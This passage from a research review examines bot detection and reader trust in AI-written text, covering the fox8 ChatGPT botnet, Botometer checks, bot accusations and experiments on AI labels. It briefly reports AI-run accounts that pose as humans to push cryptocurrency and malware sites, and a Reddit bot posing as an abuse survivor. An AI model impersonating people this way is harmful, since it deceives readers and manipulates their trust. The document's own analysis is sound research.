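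Yang and Menczer examined 100 of the accounts found through this phrase and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites, which copied articles from real news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers then searched the collection for every account that linked to these sites and found 1,140.

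These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies, followed one another and replied to each other's tweets. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets in which the accounts revealed themselves, 81% of which were refusals to write something harmful. Such tweets were probably around one in 100 of those the accounts wrote themselves (a rough estimate from the published averages), so someone who saw a single tweet would almost certainly not have seen one of them.

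Looking at whole accounts didn't help much either. Yang and Menczer say that even experts who inspected these accounts one at a time couldn't easily tell they were bots. Botometer, a widely used tool for scoring how bot-like an account is, missed nearly all of them. It was trained on older bots and didn't check for AI-written text.

The researchers also tried to find other bots with a detector that OpenAI offered at the time. It flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly sampled accounts. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had written just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

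The fox8 network can't show how many bots users miss, because researchers found it only by searching for a telltale phrase its bots had posted by mistake. A more careful operator would leave no such phrase. Yang and Menczer suspect that fox8 was only a small part of the bot activity already there.

### A million checks on Botometer

Anyone could enter a Twitter account's name on Botometer's website and get a score from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) used the site's records to study which accounts people looked up between September 2020 and June 2023.

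Programs made nearly all of the 251 million queries, often to score long lists of accounts for research. To isolate ordinary users, Elmas removed anyone who ever made more than 500 queries in a day, and anyone who made more than ten queries too fast for a person to read the results. This left about 139,000 requesters. He counts one requester looking up one account on one day as a *check*, which gives 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

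He treats each check as a sign of suspicion, but people may have had other reasons, such as testing the tool or finding proof against someone they were arguing with. Some checked their own accounts. These self-checks are probably a minority, since they would make up only 12% of the total if every requester had made one (calculated here).

Elmas compared the checked accounts with a large sample of other active accounts.

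| | Checked accounts | Other active accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| Median tweets ever posted | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| At most 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Default handle | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Tweet mainly in English | 61.8% | 33.7% |

Twitter assigns a default handle, a name followed by a long string of digits, to people who don't choose their own. Checked accounts had default handles only slightly more often than others, even though many people think such handles are typical of bots. Accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or products for sale were clearly overrepresented among the checked accounts. Fans of Korean pop groups were rarely checked, although many of them post a lot of repetitive material under invented names.

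People can only check accounts they come across, and an account with four times as many followers appears in more feeds. The comparison therefore doesn't show that older or busier accounts seem more suspicious. Exposure may also explain the differences between topics, as Elmas acknowledges. English-speaking Botometer users may have seen a lot of American politics and little Korean pop. Separating suspicion from exposure would require knowing how many people saw each account and didn't check it.

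There is better evidence that people checked accounts in response to something the accounts had just done. A 1% sample of all tweets included posts from the checked accounts on 24% of the days when someone first checked them, compared with 17% of other days.

### When many people checked the same account

Requesters checked most accounts (85%) only once in almost three years. But 801 accounts had at least one day when five or more requesters checked them. Elmas calls such a day a suspicion spike and counts 1,859 of them.

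The largest spike was for Elon Musk, whose account 217 requesters checked on 5 August 2022. He was then trying to withdraw from buying Twitter and said that the company had understated its number of bots. The requesters probably didn't think Musk was a bot but were curious how the tool would score him. This spike is the clearest sign in the data that people don't only check accounts they suspect.

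Another cluster, in October 2022, involved Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including a Ukrainian presidential adviser's. Earlier that month, Musk had blamed a "bot attack" when his followers voted against his Ukraine peace proposal. Elmas connects the two, but they were almost three weeks apart, and the checks could have had another cause.

In January 2023, between 5 and 15 requesters checked each of 212 little-known accounts within four days. Most of these accounts had default-style names. Elmas interprets these checks as many people looking for bots at the same time. A few programs using several identifiers each could have produced the same pattern, and he accepts that his filter may have missed some such programs.

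### Whether the suspected accounts were bots

When Elmas looked up the accounts in August 2026, the platform had suspended 22.3% of the 801 accounts with a spike, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general. Showing whether an ordinary check was linked to suspension would require the suspension rate for Twitter as a whole.

The January episode could account for much of the difference, because its 212 accounts make up more than a quarter of the 801. If the other 589 had the ordinary rate of 12.9%, a rate of about 48% among the January accounts would produce the overall 22.3% (calculated here). A rate that high is plausible for accounts that looked like spam. However, the difference hardly changed when Elmas adjusted for the period, each account's Botometer score and several other characteristics, which suggests that the January accounts aren't the whole explanation.

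Suspensions also don't reliably show which accounts were bots. Platforms suspend people for abuse and other offences, and people who check an account may report it. Platforms may also miss bots, so an account that stays up isn't necessarily human.

Most checks probably didn't find an obvious bot, since only 16.5% of the checked accounts scored 0.8 or higher, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or lower. Among accounts with a spike, 28.3% scored at least 0.8. Agreement among several people was therefore associated with higher scores, as it was with better judgments when readers pooled their votes.

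Nearly all of this concerns bots that didn't use language models, since ChatGPT appeared only seven months before the records end. Botometer missed the fox8 accounts, so a user who suspected one in 2023 and checked it with Botometer would probably have got a result that wrongly suggested it was human.

### The reasons people gave

After looking up an account, users could label it a bot, a human or a *cyborg* (a partly automated account) and explain why. They did so 5,710 times. Elmas used a language model to sort their explanations.

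Of the explanations for "human", 88% cited who owned the account. Users wrote, for example, that the account was their own or that they knew its owner. People whom the tool had wrongly scored as bots had an obvious reason to respond, so these answers don't represent everyone who used the site. A bot's operator could also have given these explanations.

People who chose "bot" or "cyborg" mostly explained their choice by what the account did. Posting behaviour, such as how often the account posted or whether it repeated itself, came up in 31% of the explanations for "bot" and 60% of those for "cyborg". In 27% of the "cyborg" explanations, users mentioned accounts acting together, and a tool that scores one account at a time can't detect this.

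None of the published categories covers tone, grammar or stiff phrasing, the cues that readers of isolated posts often name. Users who can open a profile apparently look for different evidence, although in 2020–2023 they also had less reason to expect fluent bots. Political content appeared in 13% of the explanations for "bot" and 29% of those for "cyborg", but it is poor evidence because many people post about politics all day.

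### "You are a bot" as an insult

In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) studied public accusations on Twitter. They collected 22 million English replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". They then trained a classifier to find the replies that accused someone of being a bot, which left about nine million.

Before 2017, the words most closely associated with "bot" in these accusations included "software", "script" and "machine". Users typically accused accounts that repeated the same greeting or sent standard replies to customers. From 2017, the closest words included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and later "shill" and "Russian". The accusations also became more hostile, while a sample of ordinary replies did not. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about political disputes.

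The researchers also obtained Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called a bot. Accounts accused before 2017 tended to have high scores, but those accused later had much lower ones. Assenmacher and colleagues conclude that "bot" had become a way of denying that an opponent was a person worth listening to.

The change in vocabulary and topics supports this conclusion better than the Botometer scores do. Botometer can miss newer kinds of bot, so some of the later accusations may have been right. The researchers also couldn't score accounts that no longer existed, which are likely to include the most blatant bots. An accusation meant as an insult can also be correct.

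Accusations of using AI in a conversation may work similarly. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), students read an exchange about ghosting (cutting off contact without explanation) in which one person answered a reasonable objection with "this feels very chatgpt". Some thought the speaker wanted to undermine the other person or end the discussion. The exchange was invented and students were asked for the speaker's motive, so their answers show how people may hear such a remark, not how often anyone uses it that way.

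### Seeing bots on the other side

People may also sincerely believe that their opponents are bots. The tendency Kenny et al. found with Twitter profiles fits this, but other evidence is mixed. Assenmacher et al. describe an experiment by Wischnewski et al. in which experienced Twitter users were more likely to take opposing accounts for bots, but participants overall were not. Wischnewski et al. suggest that the experienced users may have been using "bot" to express disagreement.

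Among 2,670 accusations between American users whose politics Assenmacher and colleagues could estimate, most went from left-leaning to right-leaning accounts. Left-leaning users also accused each other fairly often, while right-leaning users rarely accused each other. The left may have been more biased, but accurate accusers would have produced a similar pattern if more of the bots in these discussions posted right-wing messages than left-wing ones. To separate bias from accuracy, researchers would need to know which accounts were bots.

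Yang and Menczer want the public to know more about AI-powered bots, but they cite a study by Yan and colleagues to caution that telling users about bots in advance may amplify their existing biases.

### Useful signal or weapon

Elmas regards suspicion as a kind of public audit that picks up real signs of automation, while Assenmacher and colleagues advise researchers not to treat accusations as evidence of bots. The conclusions differ partly because checking an account privately and accusing it publicly are different behaviours. A curious person can check an account without calling anyone a bot in public, while someone who wants to embarrass an opponent benefits from a check only if they publish the score.

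The two studies' results are also closer than their conclusions. Across all the accounts in the Botometer records, the rank correlation between the number of checks and the bot score was 0.05. The correlation between the number of accusers and the score was 0.08 for accusations from 2017 onwards. (Zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) So in both studies, the number of people who suspected an account was only very weakly related to its score. In the Botometer records, the number of checks is informative mainly for the small group of accounts that drew unusual attention. The 530 accounts with 50 or more checks had a median score of 0.62, against 0.34 for accounts with a single check.

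A lone accusation during a political argument is therefore poor evidence that the other person is a bot. Suspicion from several people who checked independently is a reason to look more closely, especially if they point to something others can verify. The fox8 operator could have removed the refusals with a simple keyword filter, but more than a thousand accounts would still have been linking to the same three websites.

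## Experiments on suspicion and trust

A wrong guess about who wrote a post does little harm if the reader would treat the post the same way in either case. To find out whether readers would, researchers usually ask about trust, which can mean trusting the author, believing the claim, or being willing to reply and share. These don't always go together. For example, someone who is sure that a bot posted a storm warning may still believe it and pass it on. Most of the experiments below measured trust in the author.

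### Airbnb profiles and the replicant effect

In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) tested whether people trust Airbnb hosts less when they think AI wrote the hosts' profiles. Real hosts had written every profile, so any effect had to come from what participants believed about the text. Participants rated three statements about each host from 0 to 100: that the host keeps a clean and safe home, will care about the guest's needs, and won't cheat or harm the guest. The trust score was the average of the three ratings.

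In the first experiment, 389 people rated the same ten host profiles of about 50 words each. One group believed the hosts had written them. The other watched a short video of an AI system turning a host's Facebook page into a profile, and then saw a reminder label on every profile. The average trust score was 66.64 in both groups. A drop of more than two or three points would probably have shown up, judging by how much participants differed in the third experiment.

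In the second experiment, 197 people learned that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones or how many. They rated each profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". For hosts whom earlier raters had found trustworthy, each step towards "AI-generated" was associated with a trust score 2.5 points lower. For hosts whom earlier raters had found untrustworthy, the difference was only 0.8 points. Causation could run in either direction, since a participant who distrusts a host may conclude that AI wrote the profile.

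The third experiment dealt with this problem by assigning beliefs at random. The researchers had 80 people rate 100 profiles, then picked the 15 that looked most AI-written and the 15 that looked most human. Another 208 people rated five of each kind. A control group believed that hosts had written all the profiles, and three other groups expected a mixture. The table gives average trust scores calculated from the published coefficients, with gaps calculated before rounding.

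| What participants believed or did | Human-looking profiles | AI-looking profiles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| A mixture, without labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| A mixture, with AI-looking profiles labelled as generated | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| A mixture, and rated each profile for AI before trust | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

The control group trusted the AI-looking hosts slightly more, while all three groups that expected a mixture trusted them less. Compared with the control group, the gap moved by 3.1, 4.4 and 5.0 points. Jakesch and colleagues found that people distrust profiles they believe to be AI-written only when they think they are seeing a mixture. They call this the *replicant effect*, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. The effect also appeared when labels identified the supposedly AI-written profiles, so uncertainty doesn't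 seem to be the cause.

### How firm the effect is

The group without labels most resembles ordinary readers who know that bots exist. Most of its 3.1-point shift came from higher trust in the human-looking hosts (up 2.2 points), while trust in the AI-looking ones fell by only 0.9. Neither change on its own is distinguishable from chance. The shift is statistically significant only in the analysis that allows for some participants being more trusting than others. That analysis is better because each person rated ten profiles. So these participants rated AI-looking hosts lower relative to human-looking ones, but they didn't clearly lose trust in the AI-looking hosts.

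The claim that trust falls *only* in a mixture is also less certain than it sounds. In the first experiment, each participant saw only one kind of profile, AI or human, so the researchers had to compare two groups of people. The same kind of comparison in the third experiment gives a drop of 2.4 points for the labelled profiles, with a standard error of about 2.6 (both calculated here). That drop isn't clearly different from zero, or from the result of the first experiment. Comparing each participant's own ratings of AI and human profiles is much more sensitive, but it is possible only when participants see both.

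Some of the raw ratings make the effect look larger than it probably is. In the group that rated each profile for AI first, hosts averaged 78.3 when participants thought the profile was definitely human-written and 61.7 when they thought it was definitely AI-generated. If the belief had caused the whole 16.6-point difference, labels telling participants whether AI wrote the profile should have produced a gap of similar size, but they moved the gap by 4.4 points. Some participants may not have believed the labels, but much of the 16.6-point difference probably arose because disliking a profile led participants to think AI wrote it.

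### Why a mixture might matter

Jakesch and colleagues suggest that a mixture makes readers pay attention to the source. When every profile comes from the same source, the source can't help readers choose between hosts, so they rely on the content of the profiles. In a mixture, the source is another difference between hosts, and readers with only 50 words to go on may give it a lot of weight. The researchers note that they did not test this explanation directly.

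Attention alone can't explain the results, though. Participants in the first experiment had watched a video about the AI system and saw a label on every profile, so they could hardly have overlooked the source. They still trusted the hosts as much as the other group did.

Another explanation is that readers judge the host's decision to use AI. In the first experiment, the website supplied the system and every host used it, so participants could learn nothing about a particular host from its use. When AI-written and human-written profiles were mixed, participants may have assumed that some hosts had made the effort to write their own and others hadn't. One participant called AI profiles "a bit lazy" and wondered what else such hosts would be lazy about.

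Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to Airbnb. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists studies that found it in chats, online dating and email. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which participants' trust in an email fell as the researchers declared more AI involvement. That pattern fits the explanation based on effort, since a sender who leaves more to AI has presumably put in less effort.

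### One message and no mixture

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) is a useful test because each participant read only one message. In November 2024, 647 Americans imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. GPT-4o had drafted all four, each about 230 words long. In an article for the University of Michigan, Molnar describes two experiments with the same four conditions and more than 1,300 participants in total. The figures here come from the first.

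One group got no information about how Alex had produced the email. The other three read a short description of AI chatbots. One of these groups then learned that Alex had written every word, another that a chatbot had generated the whole message and Alex had changed nothing, and the third that either could be true. All participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers put the ratings on a common scale with an average of zero.

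| What readers knew about the message | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| No information | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | +0.39 |
| Could be either | +0.13 |
| AI generated it | −0.94 |

Readers who believed that AI had generated the message thought much less of Alex than readers who believed that Alex had written it. The difference was 1.69 standard deviations, several times the size of the replicant effect. It appeared without any mixture of messages, so people don't need to see a mixture to think less of someone for using AI. This fits the idea that readers judge the sender's choice, in this case Alex's decision to let a chatbot write a thank-you note. Readers may also compare a single message with all the human ones they have received before, in which case those earlier messages provide the mixture.

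Readers who were told nothing about AI use judged Alex about as favourably as those who believed that Alex had written every word, with a difference well within the range of chance. The readers who were told nothing apparently either didn't wonder about AI or gave the possibility almost no weight.

### What it costs to be unsure

Zhu and Molnar use a simple formula to interpret the uncertain group. If p is the probability that readers give to AI, then:

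impression when unsure = p × impression if AI + (1 − p) × impression if human

The averages in the table give a p of about 19%. Readers who knew that the message could be either therefore seem to have treated it as about four times as likely to be human as AI-written. Readers without information allowed little for AI. By the same formula, their impressions fit a p of only about 6%, even at the end of the 95% interval that gives the highest p (calculated here).

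Mentioning that AI might have generated the message lowered readers' impression of Alex by about half a standard deviation compared with giving no information. Readers had learned nothing new about Alex, so this is the clearest evidence in these experiments that suspicion by itself can lower trust. Their impression fell much more when they knew that AI had generated the message.

Zhu and Molnar call the impressions in the uncertain group overly positive, partly because 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But participants had done so on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or about 16% of days. The share of messages that a chatbot writes from start to finish is probably even lower, because people send many messages a day and some of this use was only editing. A guess of 19% was too low for these emails, because GPT-4o had drafted all of them,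 but it isn't obviously too low for email in general.

The formula also assumes that readers weigh the two possibilities in proportion, but they may not. Zhu and Molnar point out that people may give the sender the benefit of the doubt because they consider a false accusation worse than being fooled. People may also prefer to think well of others, especially those close to them. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and colleagues. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

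This default trust may not exist everywhere. Molnar told PsyPost that vigilance about AI had become routine in universities, and that he wanted to know whether people elsewhere shared it. Some online communities probably do. Members of r/RealOrAI, for example, leaned towards answering "AI". Readers might also react differently to posts by bot accounts than to Alex's email, because with a bot they have no real person to be disappointed in.

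### Trust in LinkedIn posts that AI had altered

The experiment in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* comes closer to ordinary reading, because participants rated the posts before anyone mentioned AI. They rated four statements on a five-point scale: the author knew the topic, the author had thought about readers, the author seemed honest and genuine, and the post was trustworthy. Joos and colleagues predicted that the AI-altered posts would score higher because they were more clearly written.

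Readers did not trust the altered posts less than the human ones. The altered posts scored 0.016 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.093 to 0.125. Ratings of transparency, such as whether it was clear what the information was based on, differed by 0.013 points (−0.113 to 0.139). Joos and colleagues explain that readers rarely noticed the alteration and so had little reason to distrust the altered posts in particular. This agrees with the result for readers who got no information about Alex.

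Suspicion could still have reduced trust. When asked later, readers labelled altered posts as AI about 21 percentage points more often than human posts. If they had the same suspicions while rating the posts, and each suspicion lowered a post's trust rating by 0.4 points, altered posts would have averaged only about 0.08 points lower than human ones (calculated here), which is consistent with the interval. If the alterations also improved the writing, that could have raised trust and hidden an even larger penalty.

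The differences between versions are also hard to reconcile with a strong penalty. Readers trusted Claude's versions 0.18 points more than Gemma's, and they trusted posts with an idea added by the model 0.23 points more than posts the model had only refined. Readers also recognised these versions as AI most often. Perhaps these posts were better, and readers would have trusted them even more without any suspicion. No author had checked the added ideas, so the higher trust in posts containing them does not show that their content was more reliable.

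One result does point to a penalty. Participants who said in the final questionnaire that they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to give the altered posts lower trust ratings than the human ones (r = −0.18). This correlation accounts for about 3% of the differences between participants. The experiment didn't manipulate suspicion, so it isn't clear whether suspicion lowered the ratings. Someone who found a post hollow may have decided afterwards that it had sounded like AI.

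In some book reviews, dislike of the writing seems to have come before suspicion of AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. In 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. These reviewers complained considerably more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did. Sometimes several reviewers of the same book independently cited concrete evidence, such as leftover ChatGPT responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic writing, which suggests that they disliked the book first. Dibia looked for suspicion only in reviews with one to three stars, so the study can't show whether suspicion lowers a book's rating.

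### Unease about supposed bots

The outside readers' unease in the second Notre Dame experiment raises a similar problem. After each thread, Radivojevic and colleagues asked these readers to rate their comfort with the replies they had marked as bot-written and with those they had left unmarked, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable). Readers were less comfortable with the replies they had marked, by far more than chance could explain (t = 70.2). Comfort also differed among correctly classified replies (t = 36.7) and among the 54 readers who had got every reply in a thread right (t = 3.1).

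The researchers conclude that people can feel discomfort when reading text from a language model even though they are bad at identifying it. But according to the earlier calculation, these readers were no more likely to mark a bot's reply than a person's. The replies that made them uneasy therefore contained no larger share of AI text than the others, so the text's real source can't explain the unease. Believing that a bot had written a reply may have made readers uneasy, or they may have marked replies they already disliked.

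Looking only at correct answers doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of belief, because readers who correctly mark an account as a bot also believe it is one. The researchers would need to compare how comfortable readers were with replies from bots and replies from humans, regardless of which they thought they were reading. Ideally, readers would give those ratings before they heard anything about bots.

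It is also unclear how uncomfortable readers were, because the paper gives test statistics but no average ratings. The largest of these statistics may be inflated, because the published regressions include a category of zero although the scale began at 1. The zeros may stand for threads in which a reader marked no bots and so never saw the question about them. If the main comparison included these zeros, it would exaggerate the discomfort, since readers tended to mark too few replies rather than too many.

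### Belief in the claim and willingness to share

There is less evidence that suspicion changes what readers believe or do. Jakesch and colleagues didn't test whether distrust would stop anyone from booking a room, and Joos and colleagues didn't measure likes, comments or shares. A drop of a few points in a host's rating might not matter to a traveller who cares mainly about price.

In the experiment with GPT-3 tweets, participants were slightly more likely to suspect AI when a tweet was false. Disbelief may well have caused the suspicion, since a reader who knows that the earth is round can reject a flat-Earth tweet without considering who wrote it. Chein and colleagues found that people were a little less willing to share texts they attributed to AI, but the direction of causation is uncertain there too.

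Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, used simulated scenarios from the video platforms Bilibili and TikTok to study whether people avoid content. They describe ambiguous AI labels as "heuristic barriers". People who see an ambiguous label are in much the same position as the readers who knew only that Alex might have used AI. But skipping a video has no social consequences, unlike ignoring a friend's thank-you note, which could hurt the friend.

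### When suspicion falls on human authors

Every host in the Airbnb experiments was a real person who had written their own profile. Any hosts who lost trust because their profiles looked AI-written were therefore people whose style happened to match what readers expected from a machine. Suspicion of AI can reduce trust in human authors like these, even if it doesn't affect those who sound unmistakably human.

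The Airbnb experiments found no sign of a broader spillover that lowers trust in everyone, including people who don't sound like AI. Human-looking hosts scored between 0.1 and 2.2 points higher in the groups that expected a mixture than in the control group. These differences could be due to chance, and the results don't rule out a small loss of trust. For the group without labels, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 7 (calculated here).

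Zhu and Molnar's result is less reassuring. Readers who knew only that AI might have been involved thought less of Alex, and even a sender who had written every word could not have avoided this. The Airbnb result may differ because readers of several profiles can suspect some hosts and feel more confident about the rest, while readers of a single message have only one person to suspect. Social media users can compare many posts in a feed, but not when they receive a private message or a lone reply from a stranger.

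In a feed where humans write most posts, human authors would suffer most of the loss of trust caused by suspicion. If 5% of posts involved AI, readers suspected each kind of post as often as they did in the LinkedIn experiment, and each suspicion reduced trust by the same amount, human authors would suffer about 90% of the loss (calculated here). Readers who aren't looking for AI would probably suspect fewer posts of both kinds, but human authors would still suffer most of the loss unless wrong suspicions fell by a much larger proportion than correct ones.

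Suspicion of AI use is unlikely to harm all human authors equally, and *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* raises the question of whether some social groups suffer more from it than others.

To measure spillover in a feed directly, researchers could warn a randomly chosen half of the readers about bots and show everyone the same mix of human and AI posts. They would compare how much the two groups believed the claims, trusted the authors and wanted to share the posts. The spillover would be the warning's effect on ratings of the human posts. Researchers would have to collect these ratings before asking readers who wrote each post, because that question can also make readers suspicious. In the third Airbnb experiment, the gap in trust between AI-looking and human-looking hosts was largest among participants who first had to rate whether each profile seemed AI-written, although the differences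 between the three mixture groups could be due to chance.

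## Experiments with labels that say a text is AI-made

Readers who suspect that AI wrote a text are guessing, and they may suspect it only because the text is bad. An AI label removes most of the guesswork. Researchers can also show the label to a random half of the readers, so that any difference in the responses comes from the label and not from the writing. These experiments show how people treat a text when they believe they know that AI wrote it.

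### Headlines with and without a label

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines laid out like Facebook posts. In late summer 2023, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 of them. Half of the headlines were true and half false, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written half of each kind from the full text of the article. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy on a six-point scale, and the others rated how likely they were to share them.

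Labelling the AI headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points and readers' willingness to share them by 0.12, though the second drop could be due to chance. The drops were about the same for true and false headlines, so the label didn't help readers tell them apart. Labelling false headlines as false lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times the AI label's effect on the two measures combined (0.17).

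In another group, the researchers put the AI label on half of the human-written headlines. These scored 0.12 to 0.20 points lower than unlabelled headlines, depending on which unlabelled headlines they are compared with. Mistakenly labelling a human-written headline as AI-made therefore lowers its score about as much as correctly labelling an AI-written one.

Participants who saw no labels rated the ChatGPT headlines 0.23 points higher for accuracy than the human originals. The label lowered ratings by about the same amount, so a labelled ChatGPT headline ended up roughly as believable as an unlabelled human one. Röttger and colleagues also report that readers who didn't know about the AI trusted AI-assisted writers more. Anyone who compares labelled AI posts with ordinary human posts on a platform may therefore find no difference and wrongly conclude that the label has no effect.

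The participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website for paid studies. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better. It also found that a label lowered an article's perceived accuracy.

### What readers take the label to mean

In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw no labels, and four groups saw a label on every AI headline. Three of those four also read a definition of "AI-generated". The table gives the label's effect on accuracy and sharing ratings combined.

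| What participants read about "AI-generated" | Change in rating (six-point scales) |
|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No detectable change (p = 0.91) |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No detectable change (p = 0.32) |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

A label with no explanation had about the same effect as one explained as meaning that AI had done everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless they learn otherwise.

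Participants' descriptions only partly support this. Those who had read no definition tended to agree that the label means AI wrote the whole article (5.1 on a seven-point scale), but to disagree that it means AI chose the topic (3.3). They seem to picture AI doing all the writing, though possibly with a person in charge.

Someone who drafts a LinkedIn post and has Claude tidy it up would lose credibility under a bare "AI-generated" label because readers would imagine more AI involvement than there was. A label saying that AI had improved the wording might not hurt their credibility at all. However, participants in the experiment read the definition immediately before the task, answered a question about it and then saw it again. Few people scrolling through a feed would study a label so carefully.

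### Health posts in China

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, Li and Yang (2024) found that labels had no overall effect on how accurate readers thought the texts were. In April 2024, 800 people in China each read four texts of about 270 words on average about health and food: a true and a false news item, and a true and a false advertisement. The true texts were already in circulation, and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. Half of the participants saw "Content generated by AI" with a yellow warning sign at the lower left of every text.

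On a seven-point scale, the average accuracy rating was 4.74 with the label and 4.75 without it (calculated from the published means). Ratings of credibility and willingness to share didn't differ reliably either.

The design makes this weaker evidence than 800 participants would suggest. Li and Yang didn't check whether people had noticed the label. They describe the assignment as random, but they filled the labelled group before recruiting the unlabelled one, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also excluded 157 people for finishing in under 151.8 seconds. They call this the minimum time for careful reading, but it is the average time of seven test readers, four of whom were faster.

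The label did affect willingness to share, lowering it by 0.18 points for the true texts and raising it by 0.10 for the false ones (calculated here). Neither change is large, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). The Debrief describes an experiment on science posts, with more than 400 participants, in which the label similarly made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible.

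If this pattern is real, labels could do some harm, because they would narrow the gap in how much people believe true and false posts. However, Altay and Gilardi did not find this pattern in the headlines they tested. In two experiments with 11,044 participants, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels on political news posts with AI images lowered belief and willingness to share even when the claims were true. The evidence that labels make true posts less believable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make false posts more believable.

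### Whether a label makes a message less persuasive

Readers can think less of a message and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it and rated their support again. Few people had firm views on the four policies used, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes.

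GPT-4o wrote all the messages. One group was told that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and the third was told nothing about the author. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. In the unlabelled group, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose by 0.1 points more with the AI label than without any label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label may have removed up to about a sixth of the message's effect, but probably not more. The label had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on their willingness to share it.

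The comparison with the human expert is less clear. Support rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human expert label, and by 1.8 points less among people who believed the label they saw. The interval for the second difference (AI minus human) runs from −3.7 to 0.1, so a small preference for the human expert is quite possible. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one (by 3.1 points), but this was one of several subgroups the researchers tested.

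Other experiments asked readers for their opinion of the message or its author, and these more often found that an AI label lowered it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, learning that AI had written some advice made people rate the source as less competent, but it didn't change how good they found the advice or whether they meant to use it. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made both AI-written and human-written messages seem less persuasive.

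Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of a political message's quality don't necessarily match its effect on opinions. A reader may consider AI a poor substitute for an expert and still think its argument makes sense.

The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested were close to a best case for AI. They relied on evidence and expert endorsement, the researchers had corrected factual errors, and the label described the model as an expert. Readers can assess such arguments without knowing who wrote them, but a personal story is harder to separate from its writer. When one of the Zurich bots on Reddit posed as a survivor of statutory rape, much of the comment's force depended on the writer having lived through it, and readers would have known from an AI label that this was false. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for more personal, human-sounding messages, but they didn't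 test any.

### How far the results disagree

The studies used different scales, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The table rescales the main results so that 100 points is the full length of each scale. The conversions, and the intervals for Li and Yang, are calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | What readers rated | Effect of the AI label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
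| Altay and Gilardi, first | Accuracy of headlines | −4.2 | −6.6 to −1.6 |
| Altay and Gilardi, first | Willingness to share | −2.4 | −6.8 to +2.0 |
| Altay and Gilardi, second | Accuracy of headlines | −2.4 | −4.0 to −0.8 |
| Altay and Gilardi, second | Willingness to share | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.4 |
| Li and Yang | Accuracy of health texts | −0.1 | −2.4 to +2.2 |
| Li and Yang | Willingness to share | −0.7 | −3.6 to +2.3 |
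| Gallegos and colleagues | Support for the policy | +0.1 | −1.7 to +2.0 |

The intervals overlap a good deal. Li and Yang's result is compatible with the smaller accuracy penalty in the second headline experiment, but hard to reconcile with the larger one in the first. For text, the label appears to lower belief by between zero and about four points out of 100.

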